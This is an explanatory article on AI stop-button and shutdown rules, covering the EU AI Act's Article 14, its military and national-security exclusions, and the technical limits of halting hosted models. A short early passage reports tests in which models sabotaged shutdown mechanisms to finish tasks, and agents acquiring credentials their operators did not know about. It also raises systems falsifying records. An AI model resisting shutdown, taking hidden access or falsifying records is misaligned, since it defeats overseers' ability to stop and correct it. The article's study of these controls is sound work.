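# Stop-button and shutdown requirements in AI law, and how they treat military AI

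## What it means to require that an AI system can be stopped

A stop requirement is a rule that somebody must be able to halt an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or the model inside it. Some rules require a manufacturer to build in a control for the person using the product. Others require the company that runs a model to be able to shut it down, and still others let a government order the shutdown. The phrase "stop button" comes from the European Union's AI Act of 2024, "full shutdown" from a bill that California's governor vetoed in the same year, and "kill switch" from a bill that two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in July 2026. The AI Act excludes military uses, while the American texts either treat them differently or do not address them.

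Binding stop requirements are still rare. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveys forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and finds such a requirement in seven. Only three of these apply to a system while it is running. The other four act on a service or a licence rather than the system itself.

### Models and systems

An AI model is a trained program consisting of a very large set of numbers (the weights) and the code that uses them to turn an input into an output. An AI system is a product built around a model, including its interfaces, sensors or, in a military product, weapons. One model can be used in thousands of systems. The same language model may answer customers on a bank's website, write software for an engineer and summarise reports for a ministry.

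The distinction matters because a model only produces output. Perez explains that when a user asks a model to send an email, the model produces a request, and ordinary software with access to the email account sends the email. If only the model is halted, that software keeps running and still has any requests it already received, while halting only the software leaves the model available to every other system that uses it.

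The same division matters for a worry peculiar to AI, that a system might resist being stopped. In tests by Schlatter and colleagues that Perez recounts, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. The tests were stylised, and in a different benchmark built from realistic and harmless scenarios, the rate of resistance was roughly 16%. Resistance takes effect only if the surrounding software carries it out, so Perez wants stops to rely on controls that the model cannot alter, such as revoking a password, closing an account or cutting a connection.

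This works only if somebody knows which accounts the system holds. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) notes that during testing, AI agents (systems that act through software tools with little supervision) have already acquired and used credentials that their operators did not know about.

### Operator stop, supplier shutdown and ordered shutdown

An operator stop is a control that lets the person using or overseeing an AI system halt it, like the red button on a factory robot. It acts on one system, and the person pressing it can usually see what that system is doing.

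In a supplier shutdown, the company that developed or hosts a model halts it. This affects every system that depends on the model, including those that were working properly. The company may see unusual traffic across thousands of customers, but it cannot see that one of them is a hospital performing surgery at the time.

In an ordered shutdown, a public authority orders a company to shut down an AI system. The authority typically has no switch itself, so its order can achieve only what the company is able to do. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its Claude models. The company could not sort its users by nationality and, as Perez recounts, withdrew both models from everyone.

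### Why a hosted model has no single switch

Most people use the leading models over the internet, sending requests to servers that the company owns or rents. No single computer could handle all the requests, so the company loads the same weights onto many machines, often in several data centres, and software spreads the requests among these copies. If an engineer unplugs one machine, the software is designed to send its share of the work to the others. Colgan and colleagues add that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run it are more numerous, smaller and less visible than those that could have trained it. Cutting the electricity may not stop a model either, because in two recent events backup power kept data centres running after they lost their connection to the grid. To shut down a hosted model, the company therefore has to block the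 route by which requests come in, or take down the copies one by one, and then check that none is still answering.

The procedure can be quick where one company controls all the servers. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026) that a local cut-off switch is "probably technically trivial", but that a global one would be almost impossible.

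Developers of open-weight models publish the model files for anyone to run, and they cannot switch off the copies that people have downloaded. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutting down a system confined to data centres as relatively straightforward, and shutting down one spread widely across personal computers as much more difficult. The passage concerns a rogue AI that has spread, but the difficulty is the same when people have made the copies on purpose.

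A developer can also lose control without publishing anything. Colgan and colleagues sketch a case in which a firm licenses a closed model, retrains it for cyber operations and runs it on leased machines. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no way to stop the retrained model. A developer would have much the same problem with a customer that runs a model on its own closed network.

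### Five questions to ask of any stop requirement

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers who want kill switches have left unclear who pulls the trigger, what it shuts off and when that is justified. Adding speed and outcome to their complaint gives five questions:

Requirements that an AI system can be stopped can differ in what must stop, who can stop it, what triggers the stop, how fast it must work and what state must result. The requirement may cover one system, a model wherever it runs, or the training of a new model. The operator, the supplier or a public authority may have the power to stop it. The trigger may be a person's judgement, a defined incident, or a measurement that crosses a threshold.

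In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues (2026) contrast cutting power to a single chip with cutting it to a whole data centre, and warn that broader actions may do more collateral damage. They advise officials to look for the least disruptive measure that would end an incident.

Giving someone the power to stop a machine does not ensure that they will use it. In February 2026, an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, trapped a man by his clothing. Perez describes how passengers walked past for more than twenty minutes without anyone pressing the marked stop button. The man died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders of the buttons, and when the same escalator caught a second person in July, it was stopped within about two minutes. Anyone can see the danger on an escalator, but it is harder to decide when an AI system should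 be stopped, because the company that profits from the system often judges whether it has become dangerous, and a capable system may falsify the records on which that judgement rests.

How quickly a system must be stopped depends on how quickly it can do harm. A court that takes a month to suspend a biased scoring tool may still prevent some harm. An agent with access to a brokerage account can sell everything in it before the owner reads the first confirmation, and a self-driving vehicle can hit someone even faster.

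Perez also tried to measure how often anyone stops a harmful AI system, using two language models to classify some 1,400 reported incidents. Of the 1,213 that remained after screening, about 80% involved no stop at all. In 632 of those, a stop would have been possible but did not exist. In 506 of the 632, the technical means were there, but nobody had the legal authority to use them or to compel their use. For physical harm, however, the technical means were missing in 51 of 64 cases.

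The figures need some caution because the database holds only reported incidents, and 18 of the 51 cases involved chatbots and similar systems, mostly in connection with self-harm or bad medical advice. The rest involved vehicles, robots and a mixed group that included missile-defence systems. For machines like these, a law that only assigned the authority to stop them would often leave whoever held it without the means to do so.

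### The safe state

Engineers worked on the question of what state a system must be in after it is stopped long before AI. A safe state is one in which the halted system causes no further danger. This is not always the same as having no power, and machine-safety standards distinguish the two. Leuze's *E-Stop*, a note from a maker of industrial sensors, explains that an emergency stop ends a dangerous movement, while an "emergency off" cuts off the energy supply.

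IEC 60204-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three categories of stop.

A category 0 stop cuts power to the machine at once. A motor that was turning then coasts down or is stopped by a mechanical brake, as Lenze's *Stop-categories (EN 60204)* explains. When a desk fan is unplugged, for example, its blades keep turning for a few seconds. On a large machine this coasting is dangerous, so Schneider Electric's *Definitions* tells users to keep everyone out of the area while the machine runs down.

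A category 1 stop uses the machine's own power to bring it to rest under control, then cuts the power. An escalator's ordinary "glide stop" works in roughly this way, slowing the steps gradually so that nobody pitches forward. The escalator's emergency button acts immediately, and pressing it needlessly can injure riders.

A category 2 stop also brings the machine to rest under control, but leaves the power on. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* lists it among the stops available to the company's robot arms. An arm can hold its position because its motors still have power. A camera drone that hovers when its pilot lets go of the controls does the same, although the standard was not written for aircraft.

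Cutting power can be dangerous. The drone would fall, and a lifting magnet would drop its load. In a chemical plant, the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, and Perez notes that an abrupt halt can set off a runaway reaction or release toxic gas. Trained operators therefore shut the plant down in a fixed order, but many plants also have automatic protection that moves the process towards safety when power or a signal fails. Engineers can make loss of power safe, but they have to design the machine that way.

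ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard on emergency stops, provides for two categories of stop, 0 and 1, both of which end with the power off. It makes exceptions for magnetic chucks, which grip the workpiece, and for braking devices, because both may have to keep working. The standard does not cover machines for which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. On the machines it covers, a single human action must trigger the stop, the stop must override every other function, and the machine must stay stopped until someone resets it by hand.

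The standard's most demanding rule is that a person must be able to press the stop button without first considering the effects, so the designer must have considered them beforehand. An operator stop on a well-understood machine can meet this test. A supplier or ordered shutdown of a widely used model is much further from meeting it, because Feldgoise and colleagues would have officials first establish where the incident comes from, who controls the means of halting it and how to verify that the halt has worked.

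Software agents add another difficulty, because a halted agent may leave behind scheduled tasks, half-finished payments and messages that other people are already acting on. Halting an agent that runs a water plant may leave a town without water. Perez found no law that defines a safe state for such a system.

The machinery rules are part of civil product law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which sets safety requirements for machinery, does not apply to weapons or to machinery specially designed for military or police purposes. Lawmakers commonly make this exclusion because product law exists to let goods circulate on a market without endangering people, while governments treat defence as their own responsibility and armed forces set their own equipment requirements. A general duty to protect people from harm would also fit poorly with weapons, which are meant to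 harm people.

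## The EU AI Act's stop button

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates AI much as other EU laws regulate products. Most of its duties concern systems it classes as high-risk, including software that screens job applicants, assesses claims for public benefits or controls part of a power grid. Article 14 requires human oversight of these systems, and the stop button is the last item on its list of what the overseers must be able to use. As of December 2026, nobody has to provide this operator stop yet, because the duty first applies in December 2027.

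### What Article 14 requires

The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. Under the current wording, which the European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces, the provider can build oversight measures into the system "when technically feasible", identify measures for the deployer (the organisation using the system) to put in place, or do both. A provider of credit-scoring software, for example, might build in a control that suspends the scoring and instruct the bank to keep staff ready to decide applications by hand.

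The provider must then supply the system in such a way that the people assigned to oversee it can do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

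A bank clerk can override one implausible credit score by rejecting it, but needs the stop button if every score since the morning looks wrong.

Article 14 requires the provider to make it possible to stop the system, and Article 26 adds duties for the deployer. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. If the deployer has reason to believe that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

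Article 14 leaves the overseer to decide when to stop the system, sets no deadline for it to halt, and does not define a safe state. Its rule on remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, is much more specific and requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law may waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum authorities.

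### How much room the qualifiers leave

Overseers must have the five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A provider may therefore argue that its system need not support all five. This argument is plausible for software that ranks job applications for a recruiter to review, since closing the program stops it with no further effect. It is much weaker for a system that opens and closes valves without human approval. No court has yet decided when a system may support fewer than five.

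The words "or a similar procedure" mean that the stop need not be a physical button. It could be an on-screen command, a key switch, or a set of written steps for disconnecting the system and continuing by hand. The procedure could also depend on equipment the provider does not supply, because the provider may leave some measures to the deployer. In every case the system must end up in a safe state, which unplugging it does not always achieve.

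The "or" between "intervene" and "interrupt" is more troublesome. Read literally, it would allow a provider to give the overseer a way to adjust a running system but no way to stop it. The Commission's summary of the article, which has no legal force, mentions monitoring, interpreting and overriding a system, but not stopping it. But the article's stated aim of preventing or minimising risks counts against the literal reading wherever an adjustment would not remove the danger.

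### When "safe state" entered the text

The European Commission, the EU's executive, had already included a stop button in its April 2021 proposal. Overseers were to be able to intervene in a system or interrupt it through a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The proposal did not specify what state the system should end up in. Overseers were to have this and the other listed abilities "as appropriate to the circumstances".

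France added the words "and proportionate" in January 2022, while it was chairing negotiations among the member states' governments, in a draft of the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). According to the accompanying note, the changes were meant to make clear that the technical requirements fell on the provider, and to keep those requirements from being "too excessive, depending on the circumstances". In the draft, overseers were still expected "fully to understand" the system's capacities and limitations, which became "to properly understand" the relevant ones in the final Act.

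The European Parliament adopted its amendments in June 2023, and EUR-Lex, the EU's database of legal texts, prints them beside the Commission's wording. Parliament accepted the phrase "appropriate and proportionate". It also wanted Article 14 to guarantee that overseers had sufficient knowledge of AI and the necessary support and authority. The final Act includes a similar requirement among the deployer's duties in Article 26.

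Parliament also added a requirement that the system stop in a safe state, except where human interference would increase the risks or impair the system's performance. The negotiators kept the requirement but dropped the exception.

The exception would have let a provider leave out the stop on the ground that halting its system was dangerous. Under the final text, the provider must either find a safe way to halt the system or persuade the authorities that a stop would not be appropriate and proportionate.

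### Which systems must comply, and from when

The Act classes an AI system as high-risk in two cases. The first is when the system is intended for one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which span eight areas, including biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and law enforcement. The second is when the system is a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device, lift or toy, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent assessment before sale. Military systems are in neither group because the Act excludes them from its scope.

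The original dates were 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2027 for products. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its main reasons for the delay are that the technical standards and the national authorities that are to supervise compliance were late. The regulation did not change the wording of Article 14.

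Many systems will be exempt for longer. A system already on the market when the rules begin to apply has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. The regulation's preamble extends this exemption to later units of the same type, if at least one unit was lawfully on the market before the rules applied. A company that launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it for years without a compliant stop function. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design does not change.

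Under the regulation, Article 14 also no longer applies directly to machinery. AI in factory robots and other machines now falls under the EU's machinery law, which already governs ordinary emergency stops. The Commission must add requirements to that law that reflect the AI Act's, including human oversight, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. For the remaining products, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where existing product law protects people well enough for the AI Act's requirements to be limited.

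### Standards and guidelines

Laws of this kind usually leave technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the law. A standard on human oversight could specify how an overseer should learn that a stop has worked, or how to test the system's state after a stop.

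That standard does not exist yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023. The standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had completed one harmonised standard, and the rest were still in development. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* identifies the completed standard as EN 18286:2026. It covers quality management at companies that provide AI systems, so it does not specify what a stop control must do.

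The drafting of the standards has also drawn criticism for its secrecy. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) records a request of 27 November 2026 that the Commission make the process more open. The request matters for the stop button because the people who draft the standards will in practice largely decide what Article 14 leaves open, such as what counts as safe.

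The Commission must also issue guidelines on how to apply Articles 8 to 15, including Article 14 on human oversight. The 2026 amendments require guidelines on the deployer's duties in Article 26 as well. The amendments set a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on how the Act interacts with product law, but none for the guidelines on oversight. Until a standard or guideline is available, each provider must decide what counts as an adequate stop and be ready to defend that decision to a supervisory authority.

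### Halting the AI in a water network

Suppose a city's water company uses an AI system to control the pumps and valves that keep its pipes under pressure. Annex III covers AI systems intended as safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Under the 2026 amendments, software used solely to improve performance, for example by saving electricity, is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A failure of the water company's system probably would, because low pressure can draw dirty water into leaking pipes and a sudden surge can burst a main.

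One night the overseer notices that the AI is steadily raising the pressure in one district. Cutting the power to the pumps would stop the rise, but it would leave homes and fire hydrants without water, and the sudden halt could send a damaging pressure wave through the pipes. Freezing every pump and valve at its last setting would be safer for a while, but by morning demand would have changed and a reservoir might be running dry or overflowing.

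A better stop button would disconnect the AI from the machinery it controls. Pressing the button would block all new commands from the AI and discard those still waiting. A simple conventional controller, with fixed upper and lower limits, would then bring the pressure gradually to a preset level. This would leave the system in a safe state, with the AI halted and the pumps running. The overseer would check the result on gauges that do not depend on the AI, which would stay disconnected until a person reconnected it.

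The provider would have to build in the block and the fallback controller, or tell the water company exactly what to install. The provider would also have to test the switch to the fallback, since a controller that has never run under load may fail. The water company would need someone on the night shift who can run the network without the AI. If its staff have lost those skills, they have good reason not to press the button, even if it works.

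If the water company itself puts a general-purpose assistant in charge of the pumps, it gives the assistant a high-risk purpose. The company then becomes the provider under Article 25 and must design the stop. The original supplier has to help with documents and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. Many suppliers of general-purpose tools therefore have an incentive to include such a clause.

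### Whether overseers notice and intervene

A stop control depends on someone noticing the fault in time, and people who work with a usually reliable machine often fail to do so. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students in a simulated flying task had to watch a set of gauges, and some also had a computer aid that announced when a response was needed. The students knew the gauges were always right and the aid was not perfect. When the aid missed an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid made a recommendation that the gauges contradicted, students using it followed the recommendation in about 65% of cases.

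Expertise only partly protects against automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Very experienced radiologists assessed 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

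Both experiments tested whether people correct individual errors, which is closer to overriding an output than to stopping a system. A fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona, is more relevant to stopping. In March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The operator, who was there to take control when needed, had been looking at a phone and looked up about one second before the collision.

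Article 14 mentions automation bias, but requires only that overseers be enabled to remain aware of it. Awareness may not help much: in their research review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that the bias affects experts as well as novices, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. Practice with real failures seems more useful than warnings. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found in 2008 that operators who had experienced failures of an automated aid during training checked its advice more carefully afterwards, though still not completely.

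Green goes further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a study of 41 such policies. He argues that people cannot do what these policies expect, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed tools. On this view, a stop button could do harm by reassuring people who should be asking whether to use the system at all.

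Defenders of the Act can reply that it does not rely on the overseer alone. Article 14 directs human oversight particularly at risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements, including risk management, record-keeping, accuracy and robustness. In the water network, fixed pressure limits would work whether or not anyone was watching. This reply answers the charge that the Act depends on human vigilance, but defenders who make it also concede that a stop button is a poor defence against fast failures.

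The stop button is more useful when harm builds up slowly, such as through a month of biased scores, and when an alarm, a complaint or a colleague has already drawn attention to the problem. The experiments therefore support pairing the button with independent alarms and regular drills. Article 14 does not expressly require either, but without them a provider could hardly show that oversight of a dangerous system is effective.

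### What the Commission can do about a model

Article 14 applies to AI systems, so the developer of a general-purpose model, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants, does not have to supply a stop button for the model. If another company builds the model into a high-risk system, that company must provide the stop button. Article 25 requires the company to agree in writing with the model's supplier on the information, technical access and other help it needs to comply. A careful company would also use the agreement to settle what happens to its system if the supplier shuts the model down.

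For models, the Act's *Article 93* lets the European Commission request three kinds of measure from a provider "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission may ask the provider to comply with its ordinary duties, such as documentation. It may ask for measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at EU level. It may also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. Only the measures to reduce a risk require the evaluation, and the clause on withdrawal adds no test beyond necessity and appropriateness.

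The Commission's power to "request" measures comes close to a power to order a shutdown, because fines back it. Under *Article 101*, a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to carry out a requested measure risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the Commission's AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments there to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding. Under *Article 92*, the Commission may also appoint independent experts and request access to the model and its source code to find out what the model can do.

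The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, so it is less clear what either would involve for a model. Withdrawing a system means preventing its further supply, while recalling it means getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling its use. If the definition of recall were applied by analogy to a hosted model, the company would have to cut off its customers in the EU. It would not obviously have to switch the model off for customers elsewhere or for its own staff. A recall would also not affect copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

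The Commission has had these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. According to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, most of the companies with the most advanced models have signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary text on how to meet the Act's duties for models. Signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and otherwise to take steps that can include restricting, withdrawing or recalling it.

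The company makes that judgement itself, using criteria that it has largely written, but the Code requires it to assign responsibility for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities to assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works.

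When the same company or group makes both a general-purpose model and a system based on it, as with many chatbots, the 2026 amendments in most cases also put the system under the AI Office's supervision. The Office can order corrective action, including withdrawal or recall of the system, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover until the company complies. Because the Act defines withdrawal and recall for systems, such an order would have a clearer legal basis than one aimed at the model. It would not stop other companies' products based on the same model.

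In November 2026 the Commission was still gathering information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of recent safety incidents, including their number, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. In an open letter, three civil-society organisations, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, urged EU leaders to make sure the Commission follows up its questions with its full powers, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

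## How the EU AI Act excludes military and national-security AI

The AI Act requires a stop button only for systems within its scope, and Article 2(3) excludes military, defence and national-security AI. The exclusion depends on the purpose a system serves, regardless of who owns it. The same camera software can therefore be outside the Act while soldiers use it to guard a base, then come under the Act when the police borrow it for police work.

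### The wording of Article 2(3)

The exclusion in Article 2 of the EU AI Act has three paragraphs. Under the first, the Act does not apply to areas outside the scope of EU law and does not affect member states' competences concerning national security. This holds whatever type of body a state entrusts with the work, including a private company hired to run an intelligence agency's computers.

The next paragraph excludes AI systems from the Act "where and in so far" as someone supplies or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", with or without modification. Again, the type of entity is irrelevant. The paragraph lists placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it as separate events, so a manufacturer may have duties under the Act when it sells a system even though an army that later uses the same system has none.

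The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. Italy's Carabinieri, for example, belong to the armed forces but also do ordinary police work. If they used one face-recognition system both to protect a base abroad and to look for burglars at home, the system would not serve exclusively military purposes, and the Act would apply at least to the police work.

The last paragraph of the exclusion covers systems that nobody supplies in the EU. The Act normally applies to a foreign system if people use its output in the EU, but not if they use that output exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. An American company could run targeting software on servers in Virginia and send the results to a European military headquarters without coming under the Act.

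The exclusion covers AI systems but does not mention models, whereas the exclusions for scientific research in the same article cover "AI systems or AI models". On a literal reading, the developer of a general-purpose model keeps its duties under the Act even if armed forces are among its customers, and the Commission can still request that the developer restrict or withdraw the model. The text does not settle whether the same is true of a model trained solely for a defence ministry. Its developer could argue that it never placed the model on the market, or rely on the opening paragraph about national security.

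### The reasons in Recital 24

Lawmakers gave their reasons for this exclusion in *Recital 24* of the EU AI Act. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law. Courts can use them to interpret the binding articles but not to override them.

The recital bases the exclusion of military and defence uses on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state, and on the EU's common defence policy, which has its own chapter in the Treaty. Both national and common defence policy are subject to public international law, which lawmakers considered the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. For national security uses, lawmakers also cited the particular operational needs of this work and the national rules that apply to it.

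The Treaty argument is stronger for the work of intelligence agencies than for the sale of military equipment. The EU already regulates the defence market, including through two 2009 directives, one on defence procurement and the other on moving defence products between member states. A separate Treaty article allows a state to depart from EU rules where its essential security interests in arms production require it. An EU design rule for military AI would face legal challenges and probably contain an escape clause, but the Treaty does not clearly forbid one.

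International law also serves a different purpose from the AI Act. The law of armed conflict requires those who plan or carry out an attack to cancel or suspend it if the target turns out not to be a military one. This duty falls on commanders and soldiers, and does not directly require a manufacturer to build in the control they would need to comply.

### From one sentence to three paragraphs

One sentence in the Commission's April 2021 proposal excluded AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". It did not mention national security.

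In December 2022, the member states' governments agreed on a negotiating position in the Council with a much broader exclusion. It covered AI for any activity concerning the military, defence or national security, whether a public body or a private company carried it out. The governments left out the word "exclusively" and added the clause on foreign systems whose output is used in the EU. The European Parliament kept the Commission's shorter sentence in its position of June 2023.

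When negotiators reached a political deal in December 2023, the Council announced that the Act would not apply to systems used exclusively for military or defence purposes and would not affect member states' competences in national security. The final text also excludes systems used exclusively for national security purposes. It thus combines the governments' longer list of purposes with the Commission's restrictive word "exclusively".

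In *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou traces the exclusion's wording to the ePrivacy Regulation, a proposed law on confidential communications. EU governments added an almost identical clause to their version of that law in 2021. She reads that clause as their response to a 2020 defeat in the EU's highest court, which applied EU law to surveillance that governments considered a national matter.

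### Four systems and the stop-button duty

The Act requires a stop button only for high-risk systems, so a system can fall within the Act's scope without needing one.

If a company develops software that proposes artillery targets and sells it only to an army, Article 2(3) excludes both the sale and the use from the Act, even though the company is private. The Act therefore does not require the company or the army to provide a stop button. To create that duty, lawmakers would have to delete Article 2(3) and also add weapons to the high-risk class, because the sensitive uses in Annex III do not include weapons and the EU's machinery law has its own exclusion for them.

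If an army buys drones designed for inspecting power lines, it may disable their stop function or attach grenades to them without breaching the Act. Under Recital 24, a system marketed for civilian purposes falls outside the Act when someone uses it for military purposes, with or without modification. The manufacturer still has duties for its civilian sales, but for drones these come mainly from aviation law. According to the Council of the European Union's agreed text of the 2026 amendments, the Commission must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. Article 14 does not apply to the drones directly. EU aviation law also exempts aircraft while they are on military service and, unless a state chooses otherwise, on police or search-and-rescue service.

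Under the recital, the Act covers a military system that moves into civilian use, including temporary use for law enforcement. If an army lends the police a surveillance system with face recognition for the week of a summit, the police must ensure that the system complies with the Act. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, adds that the borrower must verify compliance before using the system. Identifying faces at a distance is a high-risk use, so the stop-button duty will apply once the high-risk rules take effect.

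The police would probably have to meet that duty as the provider because they would be giving the system a high-risk purpose, like the water company that puts a general-purpose assistant in charge of its pumps. They would need to find or add a safe way to stop a system that they did not build and whose technical documents may be classified. They could hardly do so in time for the summit without help from the army's supplier.

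If the army uses the same cameras after a flood, the Act applies, because disaster relief is a humanitarian purpose. The stop-button duty probably does not apply to the cameras, because Annex III does not cover software that maps flooded streets or spots people on roofs. It does cover software that decides which emergency calls get a rescue crew first, so that software would need a stop button.

The fourth system is dual-use from the start, such as face-recognition software that a company offers to both police forces and intelligence services. The Commission gives nearly the same example in its February 2025 guidelines. The Act covers the product, so the company must make sure it complies, which includes building in a means to stop it. An intelligence service that buys the software may still use it for national security without being bound by the Act. The service receives the stop button,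 but the Act does not require it to train anyone to use the button.

The company could avoid this by making a separate version for the intelligence services. Vogiatzoglou expects that companies supplying both markets will need at least two types of system, and she doubts that a version made solely to escape the Act would be profitable. If she is right, security services will often use the civilian design.

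Changing only the label would not exempt the company either. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) address a similar case, in which a provider excludes high-risk uses in its terms of service but promotes them in its examples or advertising. The Commission would still treat the system as high-risk. The draft does not discuss the military exclusion, but the same reasoning would apply to a supplier that calls its software "defence only" and demonstrates it to police forces.

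### What counts as national security

The AI Act does not define national security, and critics fear that governments will use the term to cover ordinary policing or border control. However, the EU's Court of Justice defined it in *La Quadrature du Net* (October 2020) as the interest in protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society. National security includes preventing activities, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise a country's political, economic or social structures.

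The case concerned French and Belgian laws that required telecommunications companies to keep records of their customers' communications. On the same day, the Court decided *Privacy International*, about a British law that required companies to hand such data to the intelligence agencies in bulk. The governments argued that EU law did not apply to these laws because they protected national security. The Court disagreed, holding that states may define their own security interests, but a national measure is not exempt from EU law merely because its purpose is to protect national security. EU law applied because these laws placed obligations on private companies. It would not have applied to measures the state carried out entirely itself.

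Vogiatzoglou argues that the AI Act contradicts these rulings because it excludes national-security work even when private companies carry it out. In her view, the case law is part of the EU's primary law, which ranks above the Act, so the Court could one day make the exclusion conform to the rulings.

The Court's 2020 rulings may not extend to the AI Act's national-security exclusion. In those cases, the Court was interpreting a directive regulating telecommunications companies that governments wanted to escape. Under the AI Act, a government that invokes national security is relying on an exclusion that EU lawmakers wrote. To strike it down, the judges would have to decide that lawmakers were not free to leave national-security AI unregulated, which is a larger step than the one they took in 2020.

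The case law is more useful to critics in disputes over individual systems. A court can ask whether a system serves national security and does not have to accept a ministry's claim that it does. The European Commission cites other rulings to show that road safety and the organisation of the courts do not count as national security. It also says the Act covers Europol, the EU's police agency, and Frontex, its border agency.

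The Court also distinguished between kinds of military work in a 2021 dispute between a Slovenian soldier and his government over pay for guard duty. It held that EU limits on working time do not apply to military operations or operational training, but can apply to a soldier's ordinary peacetime duties. The case did not involve AI, and the working-time directive has no exclusion like Article 2(3), but the ruling suggests that the judges would look at the particular task even when soldiers perform it.

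The Act excludes national security but covers public security, which is part of law enforcement. This is the hardest line to draw, and terrorism can fall on both sides of it. According to the Court, a threat to national security differs in nature and seriousness from the general risk of tensions, disturbances or serious crime. Vogiatzoglou objects that nobody can apply this test when a product goes on sale. A developer selling face-recognition software in 2028 cannot know whether its customer will face a specific bomb plot or the usual level of crime in 2030.

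Governments also have a reason to interpret "national security" broadly. Vogiatzoglou cites the scandal over several European governments' use of Pegasus spyware as a bad precedent for invoking national security to avoid EU oversight. Statewatch's report *Automating Authority* argues that the EU is building the infrastructure for police and border AI out of public view. If a border force classifies its system as national security and nobody challenges it, the Act does not entitle the people overseeing that system to a way of stopping it.

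Other EU law covers part of the gap. Data-protection law may still apply when private companies process personal data for a security agency, for the reasons the Court gave in 2020. A data-protection authority can then ban the processing, which could in effect halt a system that depends on the data. This comes close to an ordered shutdown, but it doesn't give an officer using the system any power to stop it when they notice it is flagging the wrong people.

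### Military systems in civilian hands

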